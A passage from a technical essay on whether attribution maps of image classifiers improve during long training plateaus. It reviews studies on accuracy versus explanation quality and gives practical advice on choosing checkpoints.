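Researchers could copy each network at epochs 100, 300 and 1,000, then train each copy for 20 more epochs while lowering its learning rate to zero. If the copies from epoch 1,000 have better explanation maps than those from epoch 100, longer training helps. If all the copies improve equally, the benefit comes from lowering the learning rate.

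At every checkpoint, the researchers would compute $\operatorname{diag}(M)$, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on the same probe set. As a control, they would freeze a copy of each network at the start of the plateau and keep measuring it. The frozen copy's scores should not change, so any rise would point to a measurement fault, such as an average that still includes old gradients.

The localisation score could be the share of attribution inside the mask. To measure faithfulness, the researchers could replace one pixel at a time with a new value from the background noise and record the average size of the change in the logit. They could then compare the pixels' ranking by this change with their ranking in the map. Unlike setting pixels to zero, drawing new values from the noise would also work in the multiplicative task. For $\operatorname{diag}(M)$, they would average the changes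 over all the images before ranking the pixels.

Before starting, they would choose the smallest change that matters, such as two percentage points in the share inside the mask. The results would then support different views:

| Result during the plateau | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The share inside the mask rises, and faithfulness rises or stays the same | Explanations keep improving |
| Both scores reach their final level while accuracy is still rising, and the maps then hardly change | Explanations settle early |
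| Faithfulness falls | Explanations get worse |
| The share inside the mask falls, but faithfulness does not | Only localisation gets worse, as when a map of a bird shrinks to its head |
| The share rises only when the learning rate falls | The improvement comes from the learning rate schedule, not from longer training |

Explanations would count as settled only if the 95% confidence interval for the late change lay entirely within two points of zero. Failing to find an improvement would not be enough.

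A network with 234 weights may behave differently from a larger one, so the experiment would need to be repeated on CLEVR-XAI with ResNet-18. Networks that start from random weights should be tested separately from those that start from ImageNet weights, because the ImageNet networks may already have stable maps when the experiment begins.

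## Accuracy as a stand-in for interpretability

Until researchers run an experiment like that, engineers have to choose checkpoints using what they already measure, which is mostly accuracy. Accuracy takes little compute to measure and requires neither masks nor a choice of attribution method. If explanation quality rises and falls with accuracy, the most accurate checkpoint is also a good choice for explanations. Some evidence supports this relationship, but most of it comes from the part of training when accuracy is still rising.

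### Evidence that the two rise together

Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct support in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*. They trained seven image classifiers for 50 epochs on each of two datasets. The first, CUB, contains bird photographs with a box around each bird. The second contains 534 photographs for detecting kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, and experts marked the tree pixels.

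After every epoch, Jia and colleagues made attribution maps with four methods: the plain gradient, a modified gradient they call BackPropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and GradientShap. They scored the maps by AUC against the annotations and correlated the 50 quality scores with the 50 test accuracies.

All 56 correlations were positive, with a median of 0.84 on CUB and 0.51 on the kahikatea photographs. This makes sense because nothing in an untrained network makes it respond more to birds than to branches. As it learns to recognise birds, its gradients should shift towards them.

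Accuracy was not clearly a better guide to explanation quality than test loss. Loss correlated more strongly with quality in 13 of the 28 cases on CUB and 10 of the 28 on the kahikatea photographs.

The most striking exception is ResNet-18 on CUB. The quality of its plain-gradient maps had a correlation of only 0.21 with accuracy, but −0.95 with loss. Those numbers conflict with others for the same network, however. If quality has correlations $r_A$ with accuracy and $r_L$ with loss, the correlation between accuracy and loss must lie in the range

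$$r_A r_L \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_A^2)(1 - r_L^2)}$$

The plain-gradient figures imply a correlation between −0.50 and 0.10, while the BackPropagation figures, 0.92 and −0.92, imply one of about −0.70 or lower. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one set of figures contains an error unless the two sets come from separate training runs.

Accuracy also correlated with explanation quality when Jia and colleagues compared the seven finished networks, with eight correlations ranging from 0.52 to 0.79. With only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one did. Inception-V3 was the most accurate network on CUB, at 76.5%, but ResNet-50, at 75.8%, had better maps with all four methods. That accuracy gap is small enough to be chance. SqueezeNet and VGG-11 are a clearer exception. With Guided Grad-CAM, SqueezeNet scored 0.678 despite its 61.4%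 accuracy, while VGG-11, at 71.7% accuracy, scored 0.526, barely above chance.

### What a correlation over a whole run misses

Jia and colleagues stopped at 50 epochs because performance was stable after that, so their runs may include little of the plateau. Longer runs would not have solved the problem, because the early rise dominates a correlation over the whole run. Two invented runs illustrate this:

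| Checkpoint | Accuracy in both runs | Quality, improving run | Quality, worsening run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

The correlation between accuracy and map quality is 0.97 in the improving run and 0.93 in the worsening one, even though quality moves in opposite directions after checkpoint 5. A high correlation therefore does not justify using accuracy as a proxy for quality. Over the last six checkpoints accuracy does not vary, so the correlation is undefined. In a real run, accuracy would fluctuate slightly and the correlation could be computed, but it would mostly reflect noise. Correlating quality with the epoch number during the plateau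 would show whether quality is rising or falling.

A larger study has a similar gap. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, trained three network designs from scratch for 200 epochs on sets of 80 ImageNet classes. For each run, they evaluated ten checkpoints of increasing accuracy, which leaves out most of the plateau.

Even while accuracy was rising, from about 10% to 80%, explanation quality did not improve consistently:

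- For Grad-CAM, the correlation between a region's score and the effect of removing it showed no consistent trend.
- The Grad-CAM maps of VGG16 and ResNet50 became more concentrated, but small changes to a picture also altered them more.
- CRAFT, a method that explains predictions by recurring visual patterns, did better on two removal tests for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. For the same networks, though, its explanations changed less when the researchers randomised the weights, which suggests that they depended less on what the network had learned.

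According to the abstract, sensitivity to small changes fell in the more complex networks, but the detailed results show it rising. The gains on removal tests also need careful interpretation, because these tests measure how much accuracy a network loses. With 80 classes, a network at 10% accuracy is less than nine points above chance, so its accuracy can't drop much however good the explanation is.

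Göller and colleagues also describe earlier work by Terzieva and colleagues, who tracked two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, during training. The attribution maps stabilised only after accuracy did. This contradicts the view that explanations settle first, but it does not show that the later maps were better.

### Choosing checkpoints with both scores

Jia and colleagues also tested whether explanation quality helps to choose a checkpoint. They used 20% of the kahikatea photographs for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing. On the validation photographs, they gave each checkpoint $f$ the score

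$$\text{score}(f) = \alpha \cdot \text{accuracy}(f) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{quality}(f)$$

and chose the checkpoint with the highest score. They repeated this ten times for each network. The average test accuracies for three values of $\alpha$ were:

| Network | Accuracy alone ($\alpha = 1$) | Both ($\alpha = 0.7$) | Quality alone ($\alpha = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.18% | 82.06% | 79.95% |
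| DenseNet | 82.42% | 83.24% | 81.37% |
| Inception-V3 | 82.20% | 82.50% | 76.87% |
| ResNet-18 | 82.72% | 82.99% | 83.08% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.43% | 83.49% | 82.64% |
| SqueezeNet | 82.01% | 81.43% | 77.28% |
| VGG-11 | 84.42% | 84.42% | 83.71% |

At $\alpha = 0.7$, the average gain over accuracy alone is 0.25 percentage points, or about one photograph in a test set of 374. With the best $\alpha$ for each network, the gains reach 0.88 points, but this means choosing $\alpha$ after seeing the test results. SqueezeNet did best with accuracy alone.

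Annotating about five of the 53 validation photographs was enough to raise AlexNet's test accuracy from 81.2% to at least 82.0%. However, choosing by explanation quality alone gave higher test accuracy with five annotated photographs (82.3%) than with all 53 (79.9%). More annotations should not make the choice worse, so chance probably played a large part.

Jia and colleagues also report that checkpoints chosen with the combined score had consistently better maps on the test photographs. This matters more for interpretability than the small gain in accuracy, because it shows that the most accurate checkpoint does not always have the best maps. Some of the better maps may have come from checkpoints before the plateau, which would match the early localisation peaks that other researchers report.

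### A change that accuracy cannot detect

Accuracy, loss and calibration all depend on the network's probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that a logit's gradient can change arbitrarily while every probability stays the same. Suppose that training adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The extra factor cancels in the softmax:

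$$\frac{e^{f_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = p_c(x)$$

The gradient, however, becomes

$$\nabla\big(f_c(x) + g(x)\big) = \nabla f_c(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

For example, a network with two inputs might have the logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$. The plain-gradient map then puts all the attribution on $x_1$. Adding $10x_2$ to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, so accuracy stays the same on any dataset. But the gradient of the first logit becomes $(1, 10)$, so the map now puts 91% of the attribution on $x_2$, which has no effect on any prediction, and $\operatorname{diag}(M)$ puts 99% there.

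*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this on VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet. A deliberate alteration of this kind badly distorted heatmaps computed from logits but did not change those computed from probabilities.

Ordinary training leaves less room for such changes. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is $p_c - 1$ for the correct class and $p_c$ for every other class, so the derivatives sum to zero. Let $w_c$ be the last-layer weights for class $c$ and $h(x)$ the activations that enter the layer. Plain gradient descent changes each $w_c$ by a multiple of its logit's derivative times $h(x)$, so the changes cancel across classes and the average weight vector $\bar{w}$ keeps its initial value. The average logit is $\bar{w}^\top h(x)$ plus a constant, so it can change only through the activations. Adam also keeps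 $\bar{w}$ fixed when there are two classes, because the two weight vectors receive equal and opposite steps, but this need not hold with more classes.

This common term could still make a map improve during the plateau. Training enlarges the differences between the logits, while $\bar{w}$ stays fixed. Suppose the difference contributes a gradient of size $k$ on a signal pixel and the common term contributes a gradient of size 1 on a background pixel. As $k$ grows from 1 to 4 to 9, the signal pixel's share of the map rises from 50% to 80% to 90%. Part of Katakam's late improvement could come from this effect, which occurs without any change in the evidence behind the predictions. Subtracting the average logit before computing the gradients would show whether it does.

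Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradient maps usually look sensible if they could be arbitrary. They hypothesize that the logits also act as a rough model of what pictures of each class look like. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with an extra objective that improves this rough model. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%, yet they report that the gradients became more explanatory.

They also advise measuring the effect of removing pixels by the change in probabilities or accuracy, because a change in a logit may come from $g$. Hesse and colleagues, however, found that for almost every method, attributions computed from logits were more faithful than those computed from probabilities. They measured faithfulness by the drop in a logit, which may favour logit attributions. Using the difference between a logit and the average logit avoids both problems, because $g$ cancels and the gradient does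 not shrink as the probability approaches 1.

### When the relevant features are known

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* tests attribution maps on networks that are known to use particular evidence. Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned one of two labels to each photograph in a set showing two similar bird species, so the birds gave no information about the label. They then altered every photograph that had one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark. A classifier that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, so one that scores over 95% must be using it.

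Even in unmarked pictures, the relevant region includes the place where a watermark would be, because its absence also reveals the label. For a nearly perfect network, almost all the attribution in a faithful map should fall in this region.

None of the five attribution methods consistently concentrated attribution on the altered regions in the networks that passed 95% accuracy. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in those regions, which covered 40% of the picture. Most maps also barely tracked the networks' growing reliance on the alteration during training, so accuracy was the better guide to what these networks used.

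The same happened with text. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on beer reviews in which only the words "a" and "the" revealed the label. The networks used attention, weights that set how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the review. Accuracy exceeded 97%, but those two words received only 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

These failures limit how far longer training can improve explanations. If an attribution method misses a watermark that the network depends on completely, a later checkpoint will not necessarily help, but a different method might.

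### Learning rate and the choice of features

After accuracy has stopped changing, networks can also differ in the evidence they use. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on data with a shortcut. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour of a handwritten digit matches its class in 97.5% of training pictures. The shape always matches but is harder to learn.

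Most networks were trained until they classified every training picture correctly. Integrated Gradients maps showed that networks with a low learning rate relied more on shortcuts, while those with a high rate moved towards the intended features. Training further until the loss was below 0.00001 barely changed test accuracy at either rate, and the differences between the rates remained.

On an unbiased test set, in which colour and class are unrelated, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% across learning rates. A validation set with the same bias as the training data would have almost hidden this difference. If each network correctly classifies every picture whose colour matches its class, the least and most accurate networks get 64.8% and 90.6% of the other pictures right. On data where only 2.5% of pictures have the wrong colour, their accuracies would then be 99.1% and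 99.8%.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. A high learning rate makes the logits grow quickly, so a network that relies on colour becomes very confident in its wrong answers for the few pictures whose colour is misleading. Suppose that 2.5% of pictures are misleading and that the two leading logits always differ by $k$. At $k = 1$, the misleading pictures account for about 10% of the total loss. At $k = 5$, they account for 95%, so they dominate the updates and reduce the network's reliance on colour.

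This process seems to happen early. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Barsbey and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 at different times. Lowering it at step 1,000, about two epochs at their usual batch size, kept almost all the benefit of the high rate. They measured accuracy, not maps, but the result suggests that training longer at a low rate may not replace a shortcut learned at the start.

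### Comparisons across networks

Engineers also use accuracy to choose between different networks, but recent comparisons give little reason to expect the more accurate network to have better explanations. Hesse and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to have less faithful attributions. Going from 18 to 152 layers raised the accuracy of their ResNets from 70.6% to 78.8%, but faithfulness fell. BagNet-33, which is easier to explain because it bases its decisions on small patches, had an accuracy of 68.4% and a faithfulness score of 0.80. The best general-purpose attribution method scored only 0.25 on ResNet-50, whose accuracy was 76.9%.

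This trade-off is between designs, so it does not mean that a single network becomes harder to explain as it trains. A deeper network computes a more complicated function, but training does not add layers.

Other work finds a weak relation rather than a negative one. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares eleven networks on three datasets with five attribution methods and finds no consistent improvement with model size. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) suggests that explanation quality depends more on the complexity of the boundaries between predicted classes than on predictive performance.

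Models that make identical predictions can still have different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between pairs of models on 24 datasets. Models that made the same predictions attributed them to different features in more than a third of cases. The main cause was a difference in hypothesis class, the kind of function a model can represent. Two checkpoints of one network belong to the same class, so their explanations should usually differ less.

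### Choosing a checkpoint in practice

An engineer should first decide what the explanation map is for, because the best checkpoint for outlining a tumour may be a poor choice for finding shortcuts the network has learned.

The attribution method needs testing before it is used to compare checkpoints. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" on networks that are guaranteed to use a known feature. If the method does not highlight that feature, its scores are a poor basis for choosing between checkpoints.

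The engineer can then save several checkpoints during the plateau and treat them as tied if their accuracies differ by less than the measurement error. Choosing among the tied checkpoints by explanation quality loses no measurable accuracy. It also avoids the need to choose $\alpha$, which is hard to interpret because accuracy and explanation quality vary over different ranges. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, for instance, accuracy on CUB ranged from 50% to 77% across the finished networks, while the AUC with GradientShap ranged only from 0.62 to 0.65.

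The selected checkpoint's score will usually be too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores contain independent random errors, the best score will be on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. Scoring the selected checkpoint on a second set of images that played no part in the choice gives a fairer estimate.

Several other checks are useful before stopping:

- Test the network on examples where a likely shortcut fails, such as boats on dry land. A stable map can still point to a shortcut, as Dhayalkar's planted tokens showed.
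- Before comparing checkpoints, lower the learning rate in the same way for each, subtract the average logit and compute the maps afresh.
- Explain predictions with the checkpoint that made them. A clearer map from epoch 100 does not explain a diagnosis that a doctor received from the network at epoch 85.

If the explanation scores do not differ by more than their errors, nothing is gained by training further for the sake of the maps.

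Measuring maps takes far less time than more training. At the speeds Katakam reports, plain-gradient maps for 500 pictures take about six seconds, and Integrated Gradients maps take about 66 seconds. A saved ResNet-18 takes up less than 50 megabytes. Tests that change the network take longer. Hesse and colleagues needed about seven hours to fine-tune one ResNet-50 for theirs.

Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of training epochs. Extending a run from 85 to 100 epochs adds about 18%, and extending it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the time by ten. Repeating the run with several seeds multiplies it again. Barsbey and colleagues used four A100 GPUs for 400 hours in total, mostly to compare settings on small images.

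If longer training makes the probabilities less reliable, engineers can often correct them afterwards by dividing every logit by a constant chosen on validation data. This does not change the predictions or the pattern of the maps. A network that has begun to fit mislabelled pictures or drop useful features is harder to repair, so earlier checkpoints are worth keeping even when a run continues.
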